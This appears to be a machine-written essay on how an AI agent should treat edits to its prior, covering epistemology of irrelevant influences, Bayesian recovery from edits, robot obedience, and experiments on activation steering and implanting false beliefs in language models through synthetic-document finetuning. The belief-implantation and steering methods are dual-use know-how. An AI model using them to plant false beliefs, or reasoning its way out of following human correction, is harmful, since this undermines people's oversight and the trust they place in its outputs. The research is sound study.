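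This distinction matches the one between overwriting a credence and editing a prior. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, notes that a Bayesian can think of an agent's standards as its prior and conditional probabilities. If an operator overwrites the agent's credence with 0.99 but leaves a prior of 0.2, the agent's belief violates its own standards, and on Elga's view it should return to the credence those standards support. If the operator rewrites the prior and everything that depends on it, the agent's standards now support 0.99, and the log entry alone gives it no reason to change its credence.

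Elga supports this with a story about twins, Jack and Jill. When the twins were infants, their parents tossed a coin to decide which would get a treatment that made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which would get the opposite treatment. Jill grows up believing in God. Elga thinks it can be reasonable to stand by a judgment while believing that a coin toss determined how one would make it, and that Jill may at some point have to say she was lucky. Otherwise, Elga argues, it would absurdly follow that Jill could never reasonably learn what her parents did, even if they showed her a video of the toss and the injection, because whatever opinion she ended up with would itself be partly a result of the toss.

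Elga's argument assumes that the treatment also influenced what Jill concludes after learning about the treatment. An agent in her position has no remaining basis for a different answer. But the agent with a log and a copy of its old odds has such a basis, so the argument doesn't show that this agent should keep 0.99.

### When two priors could both be reasonable

Schoenfield offers another reason to keep a belief, based on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational opinion. A person raised in a religious community might have become an atheist if they had grown up elsewhere, and each opinion might be rational by the standards its community teaches. If so, learning that their upbringing shaped their belief isn't evidence that the belief is irrational.

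An irrelevant influence on a belief does suggest that the belief might be false. But Schoenfield rejects the principle that people must lose confidence in a belief whenever they would think it quite likely to be false if they set aside their own reasoning. That principle would demand less confidence in every case where rational people can differ, even when no irrelevant influence is involved, so nobody who accepts permissivism can accept it.

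The permission does not extend to cases where only one answer is rational. In one of Schoenfield's examples, a person's evidence proves either a claim or its opposite. A scientist tosses a coin to pick one of the two, then zaps the person's brain so that there seems to be a good argument for it. The person should become less confident in that conclusion after learning this. So on this view, an agent whose editor set its prior to 0.99 may keep it only if someone could reasonably have started from 0.99. Many subjective Bayesians would accept this starting point, since they allow any coherent prior. Someone who thinks 0.99 is far too confident for an agent with no evidence would disagree.

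Schoenfield adds that people may sensibly refuse a pill that would replace their standards, because their current standards seem better when judged by those same standards. So an agent can have good reason to avoid an edit but, on this view, no obligation to undo it afterward.

### The case for losing confidence

Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, replies that Elga overlooks the possibility that, under an agent's own standards, discovering an irrelevant influence counts as new information that requires the agent to lower its confidence. The agent would then have broken no rule before the discovery, but would break one by keeping the same confidence afterward.

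Schechter gives a reason to think people have such standards. Other things being equal, a theory that explains a striking fact is better than one that treats it as an accident. It is striking when someone's judgments about a whole subject are reliable. If that person learns that their judgments could be reliable only by accident, they have some reason to give up one of three beliefs: that the judgments are reliable, that their reliability would be striking, or that it would be an accident. Often they should become less sure that their judgments are reliable.

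Two cases support this. In one, a person believes that a benevolent God gave them the correct standards. In the other, they believe that God tossed coins to choose among many coherent sets of standards. They can't independently prove that their standards are correct in either case, so on Elga's diagnosis they should be equally uneasy in both. But the coin-tossing God is much more unsettling. Schechter says this is because a benevolent God would explain why the person's standards are right, while a coin toss would leave it a coincidence.

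The explanation does not have to persuade a sceptic, and this matters for edits to a prior. An agent that learns a careful operator studied people's wishes before writing 0.99 has an explanation of why 0.99 might be right, but it has none if it learns the operator tossed a coin. Elga's rule treats both discoveries the same way once the agent's standards have changed, whereas the Bayes factors in the table differ between them.

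As a qualification, Schechter leaves open whether an agent can coherently distrust its most fundamental rules. Some philosophers, including Lewis, have argued that it can't, because the distrust would have to be based on those same rules. Schechter finds this argument hard to refute but also hard to accept, because it implies that nobody can rationally debate whether the rules are correct.

### How much independence to ask for

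A demand for independent support can easily be too strong. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, rejects the principle that people must lose confidence in a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or the arguments for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, had objected that a requirement of this kind leads to general scepticism, since nobody has independent grounds for ruling out that they are a brain in a vat. Vavova instead accepts a principle that asks people to lose confidence only when they have good independent reason to think they *are* mistaken.

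The distinction is between an edit that might have happened and one that probably did. In Vavova's main example, volunteers watch a video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients. Afterwards they learn that the video contained hidden cues for half of them, which led everyone in that half to conclude that pets do help. Someone who reached that conclusion now has a 50% chance of having misread the data. They can't reply that pets do help and that they were lucky to see it, because that relies on the judgment in doubt. The experimenter, who knows only that hidden cues exist, has no such reason to worry.

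An agent can make the same comparison. Suppose it has a credence of 0.99 and thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin-toss edit produced that credence and a 99% chance that sound evidence did. If it would be entitled to a credence of only 0.2 after such an edit, its overall credence should be about 0.98. If the chance of an edit is 50%, its overall credence should be about 0.6.

White also suggested that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry only because clever people at Harvard disagree with him. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would be no more trustworthy. Similarly, if an operator makes the same edit to every copy of an agent, the copies will all agree on 0.99, but their agreement is not evidence that 0.99 is correct.

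### Reading one's own prior like an instrument

Even philosophers who think an agent should lose confidence have trouble fitting this into Bayesian reasoning. Schoenfield's recent paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why, using a version of the hypoxia case. Before take-off, a pilot's prior determines how likely it is that there is enough fuel given certain dial readings, and the future state of the pilot's brain makes no difference to that probability. If the pilot later reads the dials, concludes that there is enough fuel and then learns of the hypoxia, conditionalizing on everything, including the hypoxia, leaves the pilot confident.

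This problem does not arise with ordinary instruments. An agent can discard their readings, just as it can discard a remark that turns out to be a recording. Someone who sees a red wall and then learns that their colour vision is no better than chance returns to the credence they had before looking.

Schoenfield asks whether a person could treat their own reasoning in the same way, and concludes that they can't if the reasoning is about what rationality requires. The pilot would have to start undecided about whether the dial readings support there being enough fuel, then let their own judgment settle it. But if it is rational to be undecided before making that judgment, the readings alone support neither answer, and a pilot who realises this can't accept a judgment that the readings support there being enough fuel.

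The paper ends by sketching a solution in which the pilot has two kinds of credence, one they would report at once and one they would reach after careful thought. The pilot sets the quick credence by treating the considered one as an expert's opinion, which they learn by reasoning and stop trusting when the warning arrives. Neither credence has to include uncertainty about what rationality requires.

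An artificial agent could be built this way. Its working value of P(C) would serve as the instrument, and a separate process that kept the old odds would read it. If the log showed that a coin toss had decided the edit, that process would treat 0.99 as uninformative and stay at 0.2. This also shows where Elga's position differs from the alternatives. Elga accepts that people can correct for how things look, as when they know they are wearing tinted glasses, but thinks they must sometimes rely on their considered judgments. An agent can correct an edited prior only if some part of it can treat that prior as an appearance rather than as a considered judgment.

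### What the agent needs

To discount an edit, an agent must first know about it, whether from a log, a memory or a conflict with its other beliefs.

The agent also needs beliefs about the editor. It can't tell how much weight to give the entry "P(C) set to 0.99" until it has some probability for that edit under each objective. These beliefs may come from experience. An agent that has seen many edits, and later learned what people wanted, can estimate how often editors get it right.

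Finally, the agent needs a standpoint that the edit did not change, which in the example is its copy of the old odds. An agent with the log entry and the same beliefs about editors, but no such copy, would start from odds of 99 to 1 and stay near 0.99 in every row of the table. Other standpoints can serve instead of a copy of the old prior. Riana's AI uses the number of digits on a ticket, and another agent might use beliefs about people's habits to infer what they probably want.

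### Who checks the standpoint

An editor can also change the standpoint from which the agent judges its prior's origin. If the editor also changes the stored odds that people want care rather than speed from 1:4 to 4:1, an agent that learns of a coin-toss edit will discount it and arrive at 0.8. Alternatively, the editor can leave the stored odds alone and make the agent believe that editors write 0.99 with probability 0.9 if people want care and 1/440 if they want speed. The agent then updates its old odds on the edit and gets exactly 0.99. The edited prior now passes Hanson's pre-rationality test because the test requires a prior to be consistent with the agent's beliefs about its origin, and an editor can change both.

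An agent might check its pre-prior against even earlier beliefs, but those also came from somewhere, and Hanson doesn't try to end this regress. Agents may have different pre-priors, so two agents can both satisfy the condition and still disagree, provided they also disagree about where their priors came from.

According to a comment on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Yudkowsky's answer is that justification has to stop somewhere. No one can support a belief with an endless chain of unbiased steps, so finding a bias in the process that created a prior isn't enough reason to abandon it. This is a good reply to the demand that an agent justify everything at once, but it doesn't settle which prior to stop at, so an agent that has both a prior of 0.99 and a record of 0.2 could begin from either.

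Vavova considers what happens when no independent beliefs remain. If everything Cohen believes rested on the analytic–synthetic distinction, he would have to set aside all his beliefs to assess it independently, and he would have nothing left to assess it with. The principle Vavova rejects would require him to give up all those beliefs, while the one Vavova accepts doesn't apply, because it requires revision only when there is independent reason to suspect an error. An agent whose editor changed every relevant belief is in the same position. It may be badly wrong, but it has no grounds for concluding that it is.

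When an edit changes more than a single number but less than the whole prior, the agent's ability to doubt it depends on how much the editor missed. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers can't shield it completely, but they can give it beliefs that let it repair itself when it learns that a ray has hit a particular memory cell, as long as the damage isn't too great. Copies of the prior help a great deal against such accidents. If the robot stores three copies and a ray corrupts each with an independent probability of 1%, two or more will be corrupted only about 3 times in 10,000. But an operator who knows where the copies are can change all three at once, and a majority vote among them will then return the edited prior.

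## How much of an edit later evidence can undo

If an operator changes every copy of an agent's prior, the agent has nothing to compare the new prior with, so it can't discount the edit based on its source. It may still recover without noticing the edit, because enough messages favoring the same objective will outweigh almost any prior.

### How many messages it takes

Suppose people want care, and an operator changes the agent's odds of C to S from 1:4 to 1:1000. The log odds fall from −2 to about −10, a shift of 8. "Slow down" adds 2 to the log odds and arrives four times in five, while "go on" subtracts 2 and arrives the rest of the time. The average message therefore adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, which gives

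messages needed ≈ shift in log odds ÷ average weight per message = 8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 7

(With natural logarithms, the shift is 5.5 and the average weight is 0.83, so the answer is the same.)

After about seven messages, the edited agent is back at its old odds of 1:4. An unedited agent that received the same messages would have higher odds by then, and its log-odds would always stay 8 higher. The two agents' probabilities still converge, because both approach 1.

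| Messages heard, four in five of them "slow down" | P(C) without the edit | P(C) with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.99998 | 0.996 |

The gap between the two probabilities grows before it shrinks, so the edit distorts the agent's beliefs most while it is still learning. The edit also delays the agent's decision to give up the fast manoeuvre, which it makes once P(C) passes one third. An unedited agent reaches that threshold when it has heard one more "slow down" than "go on", which takes about two messages on average. The edited agent needs a lead of five, which takes about eight.

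These figures are averages. The edited agent has a 58% chance of being back at its old odds after seven messages and a 99% chance after twenty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry gives a general theorem. If two hypotheses assign different probabilities to at least one possible outcome, observations favour the true one on average, and a long enough run of them will very probably all but eliminate the false one. The theorem also gives a minimum probability for this, which the entry describes as overly cautious. For twenty messages and a shift of 8, that minimum is only about 30%.

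The theorem doesn't depend on the prior, so a low prior for the truth only slows the agent down. The entry's example is a coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. Someone who began by thinking a fair coin 100 times more plausible than one that lands heads three times in four should now think the fair coin only 0.006 times as plausible as the other. The number of messages needed to undo an edit grows only with the logarithm of the odds. Returning from odds of 1 to a million takes about 15 messages, and from 1 to 10³⁰ about 81.

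The theorem also allows further changes to the prior, provided they don't push the probability of the true hypothesis towards zero too quickly. In this example, the edits must remove less than 1.2 bits per message on average. If the operator divides the agent's odds that people want care by 250 after every ten messages, each edit removes about 8 bits while the messages add 12, so the agent still learns that people want care. If the operator does this after every five messages, the messages add only 6 bits between edits, and the agent becomes increasingly confident that people want speed.

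All of this assumes that the agent keeps receiving messages. In the off-switch game, an agent whose prior was edited to 0.001 would act without asking. If it hears from people only when it consults them, it would not receive the evidence that would have undone the edit.

### When the observation model has changed too

The average weight of a message depends on how people speak and on how the agent interprets what they say. An operator can change the agent's interpretation by editing it, but not how people speak. The table below assumes that people still say "slow down" four times in five and that the agent starts from the edited odds of 1:1000.

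| Probability the agent gives "slow down" if C, and if S | Average weight per message | Messages needed to cancel the prior edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.17 | 46 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −1.2 | Each message makes matters worse |

With the reversed model, ten typical messages lower the odds of C from 1 in a thousand to about 1 in four million. Weakening the model does much less harm than reversing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this is because two observers who disagree about the strength of each piece of evidence will still converge if they agree on which hypothesis it favours and roughly on whether it is weak or strong.

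A robot that ignored its prior would be harder to mislead in this way. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that receive orders from an imperfect human and decide whether to follow them. One robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the objective that makes the past orders most probable. The paper proves that being wrong about how noisy the human is never changes this robot's actions. It can change the actions of the ideal Bayesian robot, because the assumed noise level determines how much evidence that robot needs to overcome its prior. In the care and speed example, a maximum likelihood robot would choose C as soon as it had heard "slow down" more often than "go on", whether it used the model in the first row or the second. An edit to the prior would not affect this robot, but it also could not benefit from a correct prior.

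### Correct edits fade as well

The calculation is the same whether the edit was a mistake or a correction. Suppose the operator knows that people want care and sets the odds to 1000:1 in favour of C, a shift of 12. But people are impatient and say "go on" three times in five. The agent still assumes that people say what fits their wishes four times in five, so the average message now subtracts 0.4. After about 30 messages the agent is back at 1:4, and more messages bring it close to certainty that people want speed.

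People depart from rationality in systematic ways, for example through loss aversion or forgetfulness, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If an agent treats these departures as random noise, repeated mistakes will look like preferences to it.

To make a correct edit last, the operator also has to correct the observation model. Suppose the agent learns that people say "slow down" 40% of the time when they want care and 20% of the time when they want speed. "Slow down" then doubles the odds of C, while "go on" reduces them by a quarter. People say "go on" 60% of the time, so the average message adds 0.15 to the log odds of C, and the same remarks that gradually undid the edit now support it.

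### Edits that no evidence reaches

Some edits to the prior are permanent, no matter how much evidence the agent gets or how well it interprets it. The simplest is setting P(C) to zero. Multiplying zero by any Bayes factor gives zero, so even a million "slow down" messages wouldn't change the agent's belief. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace the standard condition to the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that a Bayesian will eventually learn the truth if they give it a nonzero probability and the signals are informative. An operator who wants to leave room for correction should therefore keep P(C) above zero, even if it is only 1 in 10³⁰. Rounding can also turn a tiny probability into zero, which an agent can avoid by storing log odds.

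An objective the agent has never considered is in the same position as one with zero probability, but the agent's other beliefs may behave more strangely. Suppose people want quiet, which isn't among the agent's hypotheses, and such people say "slow down" half the time. On average, the messages then favor neither care nor speed, but they don't cancel exactly, so the agent's log odds between the two wander further and further from zero. After 100 messages, there is about a 70% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of them, and it is wrong in either case.

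Milli and colleagues simulated the effects of such gaps. The human's objective depended on ten features of each action, and the robot's model contained either more or fewer. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still learned to do better than a robot that follows every order. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. By this measure, an edit that removes a hypothesis is more dangerous than one that adds a useless hypothesis.

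The third kind of lasting edit shifts probability between hypotheses that predict the same observations. Suppose the agent distinguishes people who want care for its own sake from people who want it only while someone is watching, and expects the same remarks from both. The Bayes factor between the two is always 1. Evidence can raise their combined probability to nearly 1, but it can't change the ratio between them, so if an operator sets that ratio to 1:99, it stays there. (Harmful and harmless lava in inverse reward design are another such pair.)

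### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this third problem affects every attempt to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They represent a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They suppose that an agent already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person would teach it nothing more.

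Even this agent can't work out the reward function, because any reward function can produce any behaviour when paired with the right planner, for instance one that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. As a result, whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

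- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always makes the worst available choice.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to include facts like these. This part of the argument is qualitative, and the paper states it as a conjecture. But a firmer result covers the sensible explanation itself. If both the preferences and the planner are reversed, the behaviour stays the same and the description is almost as short, so simplicity can't separate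 what a person wants from its exact opposite. (The simplicity results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.)

The care and speed example has a small version of this reversal. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that people say what fits their wishes four times in five, and 10% sure that they say the opposite four times in five. It then hears a very long run of messages, 80% of them "slow down". Either people want care and usually say so, or they want speed and usually say the opposite. Both explanations fit the messages equally well, so the evidence favours C by a factor of at most 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%. An unedited agent goes from odds of 1:4 to 9:4, which is a P(C) of 0.69. An agent edited to 1:1000 never gets past 9:1000, and ends up 99% sure that people usually say the opposite of what they want.

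Acemoglu and colleagues study the same problem for two people who watch the same signals. When both know what the signals mean, they eventually agree. When they are unsure, the long-run frequency of each signal no longer reveals which state is true, and their initial differences can last. They prove that for any model in which people would come to agree, there is some vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals that leaves both people nearly certain they will end up with significantly different beliefs. Their beliefs can stay close for a long time before moving apart. So if an edited agent and an unedited one also differ slightly in how they read messages, a long period of agreement doesn't prove that the edit no longer has an effect.

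Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which preferences are likelier, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Treating someone's statements as sincere is also a normative assumption. If an operator edits these assumptions badly, the agent will never discover the mistake by observing behaviour. An edit is also the only way to fix assumptions that the designers got wrong at the start.

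Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what remains uncertain when an agent does make an assumption about rationality. They analyse three common assumptions: that people act optimally, that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a related model that favours behaviour as random as the reward allows. Different reward functions can still produce identical behaviour under these models, and the paper works out exactly which ones. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that watching people in several environments can reduce some of this ambiguity. In the case Armstrong and Mindermann describe, where the person's rationality is unknown, watching them in more environments need not help.

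Each of these models is also wrong about people. Most assume, for example, that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but the evidence suggests the rate falls with delay. Since no model will be free of error, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors each standard model can tolerate while still supporting sound inferences. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors about the reward and better models led to smaller ones. So an agent with an imperfect observation model may still recover from an edit, depending on the imperfection.

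### Suspecting a missing hypothesis

In online debates about AI safety, some people argue that a good Bayesian agent would notice when its hypotheses are inadequate. Suppose an agent is almost certain of its objective and then sees about 30 bits of contrary evidence, an observation it had given a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent should think it more likely that it has overlooked a hypothesis than that such a coincidence has occurred. It would then look for new hypotheses that fit both the old and new evidence, as physicists did when Newtonian mechanics failed. On this view, if people were plainly frightened and wanted to shut an AI down, and the AI could find no sign that they were confused, it would look for a hypothesis it had missed.

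Conditionalization alone doesn't produce this behavior, though it describes a careful scientist well. Suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, that people want care or that they want speed, and starts with odds of 1:4 for care. It then hears 55 "slow down" messages and 45 "go on" messages. If people want care, the chance of hearing so few "slow down" messages is about 1 in 70 million. But the messages are even less likely if people want speed, so the agent ends with odds of about 260,000 to 1 that people want care. Acemoglu and colleagues note that learners in standard models always attribute a seemingly impossible frequency to chance, however large the sample.

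The agent also can't rely on watching for improbable evidence. Any particular sequence of 50 typical messages has a probability of about 1 in 70 billion even when people want care, because there are so many possible sequences. The agent has to choose a feature of the evidence, such as the share of "slow down" messages, and compare it with what each hypothesis predicts.

Alternatively, the agent can include a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", with a small prior. If the catch-all makes both messages equally likely and has a prior of one in a million, then after the same 100 messages it is about 24 times as probable as care. The argument from surprise therefore works for such an agent. But the designer must decide what the catch-all predicts, and the Stanford entry warns that these likelihoods aren't objective in the way that a definite hypothesis's are. An editor can also disable the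 catch-all by setting its prior to zero. Even when the catch-all works, the agent learns only that its list is incomplete. It still has to invent a new objective, and conditionalization can't add one.

Robots can already perform a limited version of this check. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table, when the robot's model of what people care about doesn't include distance from the table. The robot estimates both the person's objective and how well that objective explains the push. If no objective explains the push well, the robot learns little from it. The original version of the method, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant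 corrections, and the robot still learned well from relevant ones.

The method can misclassify a missing objective as noise if some hypothesis on the list explains the person's input fairly well. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list gets longer, since a richer set can explain almost any single correction. Only a larger and more varied set of corrections would then show that no one hypothesis explains them all. The experiments covered only motion planning with a few possible objectives.

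Learning less has a further drawback for an edited agent, because when it stops trusting what it hears, it falls back on the edited prior. Surprising evidence can also make the agent doubt the wrong thing. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A few papers there would impress the president, but a candidate with 2,000 of them would make the president doubt the journal. Similarly, an agent edited to favour speed may hear "slow down" again and again and conclude that people are unreliable, when its prior is wrong.

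Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should obey when it suspects that its model is missing features. Their maximum likelihood robot will follow the first order it receives as long as some objective on its list would make that order the best choice. The robot uses this fact to test its model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test relies on a property of the maximum likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could serve the same purpose for the ideal Bayesian robot, which is the one that an edited prior affects.

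## Steering, prompting and training tested as changes of prior or evidence

The agents in the earlier examples store their priors and observation models as numbers that an operator can look up and change. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, does not store them this way. It computes each answer from the text it is given and billions of weights set during training. People change its behavior by adding text to its prompt, training it further, or altering its internal signals while it runs. Experiments can test whether each of these acts like new evidence or like a change of prior.

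### How activation steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns a token into a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs, without changing the weights or the prompt.

An operator who wants a model to sound happier can run it on happy and unhappy texts, average the activations for each group, and subtract the unhappy average from the happy one. The difference is a direction that separates the two groups. The operator multiplies this direction by a number m, which sets the strength of the steering, and adds the result to the model's activations. A negative m steers the model toward sounding unhappier.

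Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes a model's prior on a concept, while examples in the prompt add evidence for it. On the log-odds scale the two add up:

log odds of the concept = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept. The number a sets how much the steering counts, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each additional example count less than the one before.

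The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, roughly at right angles to the directions for other concepts. If the log odds of a concept rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along its direction, then steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. This is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior. The term for examples starts with equal weight for each one, like each "slow down" in the care and speed example, then applies a discount because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from longer prompts.

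### The persona experiments

The main experiments used five datasets, each for a different persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. The persona would answer "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 statements already answered as the persona would answer them. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer on a new statement for each combination of prompt length and steering strength.

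They then fitted the four unknown numbers to the results for some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, averaged across the five datasets, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was also 0.98 for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, although that model needed only a few examples to begin answering as the persona.

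A steady change in log odds can produce a sudden change in behaviour. The table below shows this with invented values, where b is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5, and steering adds or subtracts 2. All logarithms are natural.

| Examples in the prompt | Steered away from the persona | Not steered | Steered towards the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
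| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Steering towards the persona raises the probability of its answer by 0.10 when the prompt has no examples and by 0.38 when it has four. It also moves the point at which the persona's answer becomes the likelier one from 16 examples to 4. In general, that switch comes at

N* = [−(a × m + b) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

The switch points predicted by this formula had a correlation of 0.97 with those observed in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma.

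If real models discount later examples, an edit takes more evidence to undo than it would for the care and speed agent. When the shift in log odds doubles, that agent needs twice as many messages to reverse it, while a model with α at 0.5 needs four times as many examples. Such a model needs 16 examples to cancel a shift of 4 and 64 to cancel a shift of 8.

### What the fit does and does not establish

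The equation assumes that steering changes the log odds by the same amount for short and long prompts, and it predicts behaviour well. This counts against two other descriptions of steering. If steering overwrote the model's credence with a fixed value, further examples would not change its answers. If steering changed the observation model, each example would weigh more or less than before, and the effect of steering on the log odds would grow with the number of examples.

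A change of prior is harder to distinguish from a fixed piece of evidence. Pearl's virtual evidence adds a constant to the log odds, as a change of prior does, so the term a × m could represent either. They differ when an agent withdraws its evidence and returns to its prior, but the equation covers only the accumulation of evidence.

The fit also doesn't prove that the network stores a prior, because the researchers inferred b from the model's answers, not from its weights. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, which might be where the model represents the concept, but Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a network would do the updating. Their equation describes average behaviour better than individual responses.

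The description holds only for moderate steering. With very strong steering towards a concept, the answers drifted towards chance, even when the prompt contained many examples. If the description still held, the model would have become nearly certain of the concept. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The personas also differ from objectives. Asking a model whether it would make a statement tests which persona it is answering as, rather than what it would pursue over a series of actions. The equation also predicted behaviour in one task without personas, where the model had to learn switched sentiment labels for financial news (a correlation of 0.96), but that task didn't involve objectives either.

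Separate evidence suggests that language models are not exact Bayesians. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, a form of conservation of expected evidence, and found violations in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. "Prior" and "evidence" are therefore approximate descriptions of what such models do, even where an equation using these terms predicts well.

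### Where steering and prompting meet

Steering and prompting may also overlap inside the network. Tokens influence one another through attention heads, units that combine information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that under certain conditions, changing the activations of one existing token has exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The proof covers a single layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. In their experiments, matching generally became less accurate as the prompt got longer.

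This result means that an added word and an operator can produce the same signal at a layer. It doesn't contradict the persona experiments, which measured how behaviour varies with each intervention.

Zhu and Zhu also tested brief steering, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often had much of the effect of steering the whole answer, sometimes even when they steered only one token. They suggest that early steering can have a lasting effect partly because it changes what the model writes, and that text becomes context for the rest of the answer. If so, the edit later works partly through something closer to evidence, namely the text the model has already written.

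### Further training as a change of prior

Training changes the weights, so its effects remain when the prompt changes. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) examined whether training changes a model's prior or its knowledge of what each possibility predicts, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small networks on strings of symbols from five random processes, all equally common, and then trained them further on strings from just one. They fitted the results with a Bayesian formula that has separate terms for the prior on each process and for the probability of the symbols that process produces, which corresponds to the observation model.

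A small amount of further training greatly changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of each process. The prior shifted more slowly in larger networks. A second method, direct preference optimisation, which rewards a model for preferring one output to another, also changed the symbol probabilities, even for the favoured process. By this measure, a small amount of further training resembles a prior edit, while direct preference optimisation also edits the observation model.

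The evidence for this reading is indirect. Arora and colleagues fitted curves to seven existing language models and found that formulas with no Bayesian content did about as well as the Bayesian one, so they don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian. In the small networks, however, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of each learning curve when fitted to only the first 5%.

### Implanting a belief with documents

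An operator who wants a language model to accept a false claim can state it in the prompt or train the model on it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares how deeply these methods implant a belief. One of the 24 false claims it tested was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

They trained the model with synthetic document finetuning. They described a world in which the claim was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they gave the original model the most convincing of 20 prompts, and also tried AlphaEdit, a method that overwrites particular associations in the weights.

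Both the prompted and the trained models used the claims in related tasks. A model that accepted the baking claim might apply it when writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models often gave up the claim when told to reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against them over four turns. Trained models usually kept it under the same challenges, and some tried to persuade the second model. Letting a trained model reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

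AlphaEdit also changes the weights, but it did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without a coherent set of beliefs around it. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the questions were direct, but much worse when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere. This seems to be because varied documents bring more of the related beliefs into line with the claim.

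Some false beliefs were hard to instil even with this training. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. The probability the original model gave to a false claim was a good predictor of how well the training worked, and claims that contradicted basic knowledge needed more training documents. In this respect, the training behaves like evidence that has to overcome a prior.

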